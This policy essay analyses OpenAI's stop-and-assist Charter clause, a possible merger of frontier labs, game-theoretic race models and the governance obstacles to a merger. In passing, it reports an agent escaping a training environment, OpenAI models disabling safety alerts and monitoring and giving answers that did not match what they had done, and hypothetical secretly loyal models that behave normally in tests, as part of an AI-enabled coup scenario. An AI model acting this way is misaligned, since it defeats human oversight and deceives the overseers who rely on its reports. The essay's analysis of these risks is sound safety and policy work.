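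One of these concerns the Charter. In its memorandum with California, OpenAI agreed that the PBC "will publish" the document, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". On a narrow reading, OpenAI only has to keep the page online. On a broader reading, it assured the state that it would run the company by those principles, and ignoring one would break its word. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) takes the broader view, describing the Charter as something the PBC had to adopt. It also quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", which suggests that the office expected more than publication. Even so, the group concedes that the clause would bind the PBC legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document,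 and it isn't there.

Only the attorney general could sue OpenAI under the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the two parties. A lab that believed it deserved OpenAI's help could not sue, nor could an employee or a member of the public. OpenAI might also be able to rewrite the clause without breaking the agreement. Its nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change in the PBC's mission, but the memorandum requires no such notice for changes to the Charter, which it identifies by web address, without a date or version. A full merger would therefore require notice to the attorney general, while dropping the clause might not.

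A lawsuit would be difficult even on the broader reading. The judge would have to find that a rival was value-aligned and had a better-than-even chance of building AGI, and then order two companies to negotiate an agreement whose terms nobody has specified. The attorney general would probably do better to argue indirectly that the directors failed in their duty to the mission because they refused to consider the clause, or rejected it to protect the share price. The Charter would then be evidence of what OpenAI thought the mission required.

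California showed that it was willing to sue in November 2026, when it took the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC to court over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. But the state brought this case under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, over an attack that had already happened, whereas a case about the clause would depend on a forecast.

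Elon Musk's lawsuit did not settle how far OpenAI's founding promises bind it, so it set no precedent for the stop-and-assist clause. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* records that his lawyers questioned Brockman about OpenAI's original charter and its stated mission to serve humanity. Fortune (2026) reports that on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed to the Daily Journal when he said he would appeal.

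OpenAI has an internal body that could carry out part of the promise to stop. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors that can halt the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed and had met no resistance. But blocking a release doesn't end the research behind it, and the committee has no comparable power to make OpenAI assist anyone. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

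### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

Some people believe that the clause already applies. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a blog post that makes this argument. The post notes that Altman's predicted date for AGI had moved closer, to roughly two years away, and that public rankings placed OpenAI's best GPT models behind models from Anthropic and Google. It argues that if AGI is likely within two years and another company is ahead, OpenAI has met its own condition and should stop competing.

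OpenAI could reply that the rankings compare models people can already use, while the clause is about who will build AGI. It could also point out that labs keep some of their strongest systems private and that a single release can change the order. Altman's forecast doesn't cover Anthropic or Google, so even if he expects OpenAI to reach AGI in two years, he could accept that a rival is close and still deny that it will get there first. A high leaderboard score is also no evidence that a company is value-aligned, which OpenAI would have to decide separately.

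These replies show that it is not clear the clause has come into force. But if OpenAI could always cite the next release as a reason to continue, it would never have to stop competing in a close race, however dangerous the race became. The Charter sets the odds only slightly better than even, so it must have been meant to make OpenAI act before anyone could be sure of the result. The blog post's argument is strongest on whether another project is close to building AGI, since the leading labs say they may be about to automate AI research, and much weaker on whether that project would get close "before we do".

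Altman's own actions are the closest thing to an answer from the company. The News International reported his October remark about not losing ground to competitors, which is consistent with the clause only if he thinks no rival currently qualifies. Yet OpenAI has occasionally given up ground. Constantin reports that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI paused to fix its own safety problems, and then resumed.

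### How the clause differs from a merger

A merger and the clause would both reduce the number of labs in the race. The table compares the clause with the Demis plan as summaries of Altman's talk describe it, and allows for either a full merger or a joint venture.

| | Stop-and-assist clause | Merger or joint lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Who makes a commitment** | OpenAI alone | Every lab that joins |
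| **What sets it off** | OpenAI decides that a trusted project has come close to AGI first | The labs or their governments reach an agreement, at any stage of the race |
| **Who leads afterwards** | The project that was ahead | Whoever the agreement puts in charge |
| **Whether OpenAI survives as a company** | Probably, though perhaps without frontier research | No in a full merger, yes in a joint venture |
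| **How many labs it covers** | Two, OpenAI and the project it helps | Probably three or more |
| **What happens to rivals outside** | They keep racing, against a stronger leader | They keep racing unless governments stop them |
| **Whether it needs governments** | Not to begin with, although antitrust authorities might intervene | Yes, at least to allow the deal, and to found an international project |

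OpenAI's promise is easier to start than a merger because it is one-sided, and nobody else has to sign anything before OpenAI acts. It is also harder to keep, since OpenAI has no guarantee that Anthropic or Google would do the same if OpenAI were ahead. The clause would slightly ease the fear of slowing down alone, which prompted *Pacing the Frontier*, because OpenAI would be joining the leader and not simply falling behind. OpenAI's investors would have less reason to resist if the agreement gave OpenAI a share of the leader's profits, which the Charter does not promise.

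How much time the clause would give the leader depends on how far behind the next lab after OpenAI is. If the leader were two months ahead of OpenAI and 12 months ahead of everyone else, OpenAI's withdrawal would let the leader spend up to 12 months on safety work, instead of two, before anyone overtook it. If another lab were only three months behind, the clause would add just one month. A merger of the three labs would end the competition from both OpenAI and the third lab, which is its main advantage over the clause. A fourth lab or a Chinese project could still put pressure on the merged lab.

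The two arrangements also create different incentives before they take effect. Under the clause, a lab that gets ahead would gain the help of one of the world's richest AI companies, provided it also looked trustworthy. This could make the earlier part of the race more intense. A merger agreed in advance would instead give labs a reason to hurry because whichever had the best models when negotiations began could demand the largest share of control.

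### Three possible races

The clause works best when a trusted rival is clearly ahead. Suppose Anthropic had a 70 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI had a 20 per cent chance, and OpenAI's directors considered Anthropic careful and committed to sharing the benefits. The condition for acting would then be met on any reasonable reading. OpenAI would stop training competing models and offer Anthropic its computing power and researchers, and Anthropic would stay in charge.

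A merger would be harder to arrange in this situation because Anthropic, as the leader, would have little reason to agree to it. Anthropic would have to share control with companies it was already beating, and months of negotiation could use up much of the time the merger was meant to save. Anthropic would give up far less by accepting OpenAI's offer under the clause. But Google and others would still be racing, and if they were close behind, Anthropic might have to accept a merger anyway to gain enough time.

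The clause would not clearly oblige OpenAI to stop, however, if it were level with another lab and each believed itself the safer one, because neither would be coming close to AGI "before" the other. Even if both labs had signed the same clause, each could expect the other to stand aside. A close race also leaves a lab the least time for safety work, because a short delay is enough to lose the lead. The clause therefore fails in the kind of race that OpenAI most feared when it wrote the clause.

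The events of 30 November 2026 show why an outsider would struggle to say whether Anthropic or OpenAI should assist the other. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei delayed the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and called for a speed limit on AI development. Hours later, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. OpenAI had also paused in September, so both companies had some evidence of caution.

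A merger could avoid this disagreement. The two labs would not have to settle which was ahead or safer if they could agree on rules for a joint lab. For example, they might apply the stricter safety policy wherever their two policies differed. They would still have to agree on who ran the joint lab. The limits on intelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed would be less drastic than a merger, since both labs would stay independent and stop at the same thresholds. But Constantin notes that the two men did not specify who would check that labs kept to the limits, or what would happen to a lab that broke them.

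The last case is a leader that OpenAI does not regard as value-aligned, such as a company with a poor safety record or a hostile government's military programme. OpenAI would have no duty to help and could go on competing. The Charter encourages this, because it also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. Competing is reasonable if the leader really is dangerous, but OpenAI would be judging a rival it had strong commercial reasons to distrust. Personal hostility could also affect the judgement; Landymore calls Amodei Altman's "arch nemesis".

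A merger could at least bring such a leader under shared rules. If it joined, the other labs would gain seats on its board and some influence over what it trained and released. In return, they would have to share their technology with an organisation they did not trust. The leader would also need a strong reason to give up its independence. If it refused, the remaining labs could merge and pool their computing power to overtake it. This might be right if the leader were truly dangerous, but it would speed up the race.

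The clause could still be useful in this case if OpenAI were in third place. Suppose OpenAI distrusted the leader but trusted the second-place lab, which had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The Charter requires only that a project come close to AGI before OpenAI does, so the second lab would qualify even though it was behind the leader. OpenAI would have promised to help that lab, which would be in charge from the start. In a merger, the two companies would first have to negotiate who was in charge, while the leading lab they both distrusted kept working.

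## Whether one merged developer would be safer than several

Supporters of a merger believe that a developer without competitors could afford to slow down and make its models safe. Their argument has five premises:

1. Competition makes labs cut safety work.
2. With fewer competitors, labs cut less of it.
3. The merged developer would include everyone able to reach the frontier.
4. It would spend its lead on safety.
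5. The harm from concentrating so much power in one body is smaller than the harm from racing.

If all five are true, merging the labs would make AI safer. There is good evidence that racing harms safety. It is much less likely that every serious competitor would join, and the comparison between concentrated power and racing depends on probabilities that nobody can measure.

### How competition affects safety

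The people who build frontier models say that competition limits how careful they can be. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time for alignment research, take money and people away from it, and encourage secrecy.

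A lab that moves faster is more likely to win the market, but a catastrophe would hurt every lab, so each one counts only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this incentive. It covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through that period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three to maximise their joint profits, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together.

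The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though they don't cover a race at full speed. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Competition can also reward caution. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that labs have reasons to examine their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

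Rivals may even slow down without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. When that risk is high enough, it is no longer profitable for both to keep racing, and the leader advances only to a certain point before it waits. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, so each firm's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do.

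But restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Frontier labs keep their strongest models private for a time. Customers aren't much help either, since they can tell when a chatbot gives bad advice but not when it has learned the wrong goals. Competition therefore does most harm when labs underestimate the danger or can't see what their rivals are doing, and both are plausible today.

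### Why the number of labs matters

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented a simple model of a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

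µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, a less skilled team usually can't catch up by cutting corners, but when µ is small, almost any team can win that way.

A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds an AI that works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

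Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the cut costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium no team can do better by changing its own safety, which means that the gain equals the cost:

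*s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

If µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams would each choose 1/5, which raises the risk to 80 per cent. A shortcut improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both races. But a team in the larger race is less likely to be the winner whose shortcuts cause the disaster, so it has less reason to be careful.

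Hostility makes this worse. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for something like a race to build ever more powerful models. A merger might end the hostility by giving both companies a stake in the same result, or it might only move it inside one organisation.

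Armstrong and colleagues also considered what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second-best team allows. The table applies their formulas to all three cases, with µ = 1.

| What the teams know | Hostility | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams | Risk with five teams |
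|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| **Nobody's capability** | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| **Only their own** | 0.5 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| **Everyone's** | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| **Everyone's** | 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |

The result that ignorance is safest in every column depends partly on the assumption that even the smallest lead wins the race for certain, which weakens the apparent argument against letting labs inspect each other. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), uses a model in which luck also affects who wins. Public knowledge of everyone's capability was then often safer than private knowledge, because teams that learned they were far apart competed less. Fudenberg and Koh also favour openness, since firms in their model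 can respond to what they see.

Having fewer teams does not always reduce the risk. If µ is 5 or more and *e* is 1, the formula for uninformed teams gives zero risk for both two teams and five. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, having more teams is safer. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

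The model is also less informative about a complete merger than it looks. In the model, a lone team would choose complete safety because it has nobody to beat and precautions only slow it down. Real precautions also require money and computing power, and a monopolist might still prefer to save both.

In most newer models, fewer labs are safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that labs divide limited resources between speed and safety, and find that when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing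 labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

Polborn had earlier reached nearly the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, labs choose how tightly to restrict their technology, and the least careful lab determines the risk for everyone. A lone developer is again the safest, but two competitors are the most reckless, because a little extra risk is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. By Polborn's formula, two labs are worse than three if they value winning less than they fear a catastrophe. A merger that left one equal rival could therefore be worse than no merger.

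The 2026 model better fits how a lab divides its computing power between training and safety research, while Polborn's earlier model better fits how much freedom a lab gives a finished AI system. Labs make both decisions, so merging many labs into one looks helpful, but merging them into two may not be.

A simpler argument for fewer labs is also available: every lab that builds a superintelligence is another chance to get it wrong. If three labs each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 14 per cent. A single lab with the same 5 per cent chance would be safer, even if it were no more careful than any of the three.

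### Who would stay outside

A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would leave several serious competitors outside, and the Chinese ones would be the hardest to include. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap with American ones. A merged American lab could slow down only as much as its lead allowed, a limit that Amodei conceded in September.

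Combining the labs' computing power might extend the American lead over China, but Forethought warns that China might respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal the American weights. One lab would probably be easier to protect than three, since it would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on security, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought could not say which of these effects would be larger.

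Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is unlikely to hand over the company's research to a body run by its rivals. Meta has the money and computing power to train frontier models by itself, and Zuckerberg opposes even much milder measures. 龙 reports that Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department stop the training or use of a model that might cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also require labs to undergo at least two independent safety assessments a year. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, object that such regulation would burden newer developers and let established companies capture the regulators.

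Musk is a more complicated case, because he supported a slower pace in September but had taken Altman and Brockman to court only months earlier. SpaceX, which owns xAI, would have to give up its own frontier lab to join a company in which Altman and Brockman would probably have a large say.

Meta and xAI are willing to make some promises alongside the others. On 29 September both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. According to Gan, the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It is a much smaller commitment than a merger, and no Chinese company signed it.

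Even if every existing lab joined, employees could leave and start new ones. Anthropic began this way, when Amodei and others left OpenAI. So did Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, launched in 2025. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had released a product. After a merger, dissatisfied researchers would have more reason to start their own lab, because they could no longer move to another leading one. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not let employers enforce agreements that stop former staff from competing. It makes an exception for owners who sell their business, so these agreements might bind some of the founders after a merger but could not bind most of the staff.

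Taken literally, the claim that everyone would join is false for any merger of American companies. Supporters could make the weaker claim that the merged lab needs to include only enough competitors to stay far ahead of the rest. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this version. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the hostility *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, so the risk is 80 per cent. If a merger increased the lead to 0.6, the risk would fall to 40 per cent, even with competitors still in the race.

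That calculation assumes that the losers are harmless. But a lab in third place can also train a model that escapes or attacks other companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives one reason to worry about the labs that a merger would leave behind. Emery and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more, partly because losers tend to be the less capable teams, which cut more corners.

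The weaker claim is plausible for Meta, xAI and start-ups, which would struggle to match the combined researchers and computing power of three leading labs. It is much less convincing for China, whose government could support its own companies for as long as it wanted.

### What the merged lab would do with its lead

A merged lab could have three groups of safety researchers work on the same models without duplicating each other's work. It would have more computing power for experiments, and a discovery by one team could protect every frontier model the lab built. Its owners would bear the whole loss if one of their models caused a catastrophe, and the merged labs would no longer compete with each other. In Gan's model, a single developer with no competitors would choose the same slow pace as labs under a common rule.

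But the lab would also be able to move much faster. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. If the merged lab had three times as much computing power as each of its members had and used the same share for capability research, it would advance about 1.7 times as fast. It could cancel out the speedup by cutting that share to a third of its previous level, but someone would have to make it do so.

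How long a merged lab could wait would depend on its competitors. Gan also calculated the risk if labs under a common rule can delay by no more than 12 months. It is 47 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in a full race and 6 per cent with no limit on the delay. A merged lab with a one-year lead would be in roughly this position. Even if it used its lead well, it would miss most of the benefit that Gan attributes to coordination.

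A merged developer's own staff and backers could also push it to hurry. Forethought notes that teams within a single project might race each other. If a government had created the project to beat China, pausing would be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead. On the other hand, Forethought expects a central project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. These are normally drawbacks for a company, but here they might usefully slow development.

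Spending more on safety would not be enough if the merged lab kept developing new capabilities at the same speed. When Gan raises the share of computing power that three racing labs each devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs race faster in response, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common pace, the risk is 4 per cent. A merger agreement would therefore have to limit how fast the lab developed new capabilities, as well as guarantee a budget for safety research.

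The greatest safety loss from a merger might be the labs' independence from one another. Each lab has its own models and ways of training them, so a mistake at one need not spread to the others. According to Huxiu, OpenAI disclosed in October that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had wrongly turned off safety alerts and monitoring connections while helping to repair its systems. The models' answers about their work did not match what they had done, and OpenAI had no good explanation. If one merged lab relied on a single family of models to write its code and watch its other models, a flaw like this could affect all its safeguards at once.

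Separate labs also provide more chances to find a solution. If three labs tried different approaches to alignment, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 78 per cent. This uses the same arithmetic as the earlier calculation of risk, in which three labs looked more dangerous than one. A successful approach helps the other labs only if its inventors share it in time and the others use it, and a merger would make both easier.

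The merged lab could still pursue several approaches by funding separate teams, as CERN does with its two large detectors. But its managers could close a team that delayed a release or produced awkward results, which they couldn't do to a competing company.

Competitors also have a reason to look for each other's faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the weaknesses they found. Forethought points out that after a merger, fewer people outside the lab would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Universities and independent evaluators could do some of this work, but the lab would decide what they could see unless the law gave them access.

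The merged lab would have more time and resources for safety than the separate labs do now, but it might not use them for safety. It would probably be safer than three labs racing each other if it had a secure lead, a binding limit on how fast it develops AI, and independent teams. Without those conditions, it might develop dangerous systems sooner and have fewer people able to notice the danger.

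### Concentrated power or a race

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan called *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) in June. They said they did not want power concentrated in the hands of developers, according to ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman’s current plans for ‘phase 3’ of OpenAI?* (2026). A merger would concentrate power in developers' hands more than anything the labs have done so far.

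Supporters can answer that human extinction is permanent, while a government can break up a monopoly. They can add that a race might end with a single winner anyway, and that a planned merger would at least let others set conditions on it. This argument is strong if the worst results of a monopoly are high prices and poor service, the usual concerns of competition law.

Forethought worries about a much worse outcome, in which one project has far better AI than anyone else and a small group could use it to seize power and perhaps keep it forever. Competing labs make this harder because they have similar technology, and because each has to sell its best systems to keep up with the others. A single project could keep its best model to itself. It would also work more closely with the government, so the state and the lab would be less able to check each other.

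*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, described how such a takeover could work. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials could refuse. With AI systems in those roles, a leader could give the orders to machines instead. Someone inside a lab could also train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served one person when it mattered. And if only a few people could use the most powerful systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons, nobody else could resist them.

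A merger would make exclusive access more likely almost by definition. It would also give secret loyalties more chance to spread, because companies and governments would have only one supplier of the best models. But a race would carry the same dangers if one lab got far ahead, and it would leave less time to build protections against them.

Forethought's best guess was that centralising Western AGI development would be bad overall because of these risks, though it was very uncertain. It doubted that a merger would do much to prevent an AI takeover, since China would probably speed up and governments could regulate several labs reasonably well. It also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in Gan's main example.

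The answer depends largely on this difference. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship is as bad as a catastrophe caused by AI, and that a merger would halve the risk of catastrophe but add 5 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If someone puts the initial risk of catastrophe at 8 per cent, the merger removes 4 points of catastrophe risk and adds 5 points of dictatorship risk, so it does slightly more harm than good. If they put it at 50 per cent, the merger removes 25 points and is clearly worthwhile. Someone who considers dictatorship less terrible than extinction would accept the merger at a lower initial risk.

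Forethought published its analysis in December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents make loss of control look more likely than it did then, and they show that several labs under light regulation can still make serious mistakes. They don't make a concentration of power any less dangerous. The case for a merger is therefore stronger now, but it still fails unless the merged lab's owners and governments can keep the lab from abusing its position.

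### How a merger would differ from one winner

In the scenario Altman called terrible, one company gets so far ahead that it can cut all the others off from computing power. A merged lab might do much the same, because if former employees kept founding new firms, it could protect its position only by buying up the chips they needed or by asking governments to stop them.

The main difference between a merger and one company winning the race is that merging labs can negotiate terms, while a winner owes nothing to the companies it has beaten. The labs can demand conditions while they still have models and researchers to withhold, and governments can refuse to approve a deal that lacks those conditions. Most of this bargaining power disappears once the labs have handed over their weights, so the safeguards would have to be working by then.

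Divided control is the most important of these safeguards, because it can stop an abuse before it happens. No single person, board or government should be able to start a larger training run, release a model or change its instructions. One workable rule would let any one of several bodies stop such a step, but require most of them to approve it. The bodies would have to be independent in practice as well as on paper, unlike OpenAI's two overlapping boards.

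Forethought asks what would prevent a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful. Unlike competition, which limits a company whether or not its managers approve, internal rules work only as long as people obey them. Physical control would be more reliable. For example, the lab could train its models in data centres owned by several companies or countries, each able to shut down its own. An owner could still misuse this power or make a poor decision, but the lab could not simply overrule that owner.

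Outside inspectors would give those bodies the information they need. To find a secret loyalty, inspectors might have to examine the training data, the instructions given to models and the records of who changed them, because ordinary tests might miss a well-hidden one. They would also need the right to publish their findings and funding the lab did not control. Finding enough qualified people could be difficult after a merger, since many of the best candidates would work for the lab being inspected.

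Guaranteed access would spread the benefits of AI and make it harder for the lab to keep its abilities to itself. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. For a leading lab that still has competitors, Forethought also suggests requiring it to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. Applying this requirement to a merged lab would make it easier for competitors to catch up if the lab abused its position.

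But copies of the weights would be easier to steal and could restart the race that the merger was meant to end. Access through the lab's servers would be safer in this respect, but the lab could withdraw it at any time. Neither kind of access would prevent a coup by people who kept the best model for themselves, so access can't replace divided control or inspection.

The companies could also agree in advance on when to separate again. If inspectors found a serious breach, each company might have the right to leave with its staff, its share of the computing power and a recent copy of the weights. This would make the merger less like a permanent victory for one company, and a credible threat to leave could discourage abuse. But a new race would remain possible, and a member might use a minor breach as an excuse to start one.

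## What the companies' boards and owners would have to agree to

The only known attempt to merge two frontier labs began after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and ended within days. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter in reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined both Altman's job and a merger. Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* described the merger proposal as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take the job, and said it was unclear whether the proposal had led to serious talks.

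Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors left on the board, gave a fuller account under oath on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, another director, Helen Toner, told the board that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made first contact. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever believed these obstacles ended the talks, but he didn't know what they were.

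Sutskever testified that he had been "very unhappy" about the proposal, but could give no reason except that he did not want the merger. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive of all. Toner publicly disputed his account of her role, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The institute guesses that the two companies' agreements with investors were an obstacle to the merger. That is plausible, since Amazon and Google had both promised Anthropic billions of dollars that autumn, but nothing in Sutskever's testimony supports it.

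OpenAI's employees would have been another obstacle. Executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated him within the week. Staff at most companies have no formal vote on a merger, but a lab is worth far less without its researchers, so they can come close to blocking one by threatening to leave.

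### OpenAI's Foundation, the attorneys general and Microsoft

In 2023, four nonprofit directors could at least try to merge OpenAI with a competitor on their own authority. Many more people would have a say now. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, normally requires a merger to be approved by a company's board and then by the holders of a majority of its voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation would also have to consent, and its board overlaps so heavily with that of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) that much the same group would decide twice.

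The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on the understanding that the Foundation would stay in control, and a merger that made it one shareholder among many would end that control. The Foundation's shares are also charitable property, so the attorneys general could challenge a deal that gave it too little for its shares or its control.

Microsoft holds roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake that Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, values at about $135 billion. That figure dates from when OpenAI was worth $500 billion. OpenAI has sold new shares since, so Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now and its stake is probably worth much more.

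Microsoft's contract may give it more influence than its shares. Under the terms of April 2026, which Willison quotes, it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and receives part of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. The licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now license the same technology to a joint lab. But the companies would have to settle whether Microsoft's licence covered models that OpenAI built with Anthropic. If it did, Anthropic's owners would be giving Microsoft their technology for years. Without that coverage, Microsoft would lose much of what it had paid for, because OpenAI's best new models would come from the joint lab.

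OpenAI is still a private company. Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, calling this an "ill-advised moment" because of safety concerns (Curry, *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, 2026). Being private makes a merger somewhat easier to negotiate, since OpenAI has fewer shareholders to persuade and less to disclose. This advantage may not last, because OpenAI could still list in 2027 or later, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026).

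### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has just given up that advantage. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

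None of these shares carried much power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the offering, sets out five classes of stock with very different rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Likely role in a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% between them | Decisive only if the founders are split |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1%, from a single share | Can pass or block the merger |
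| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | Its directors can stop the merger before shareholders vote |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | Probably small, unless the founders try to overrule the trust |
| **N** | Mainly Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | No vote, but influence through contracts |

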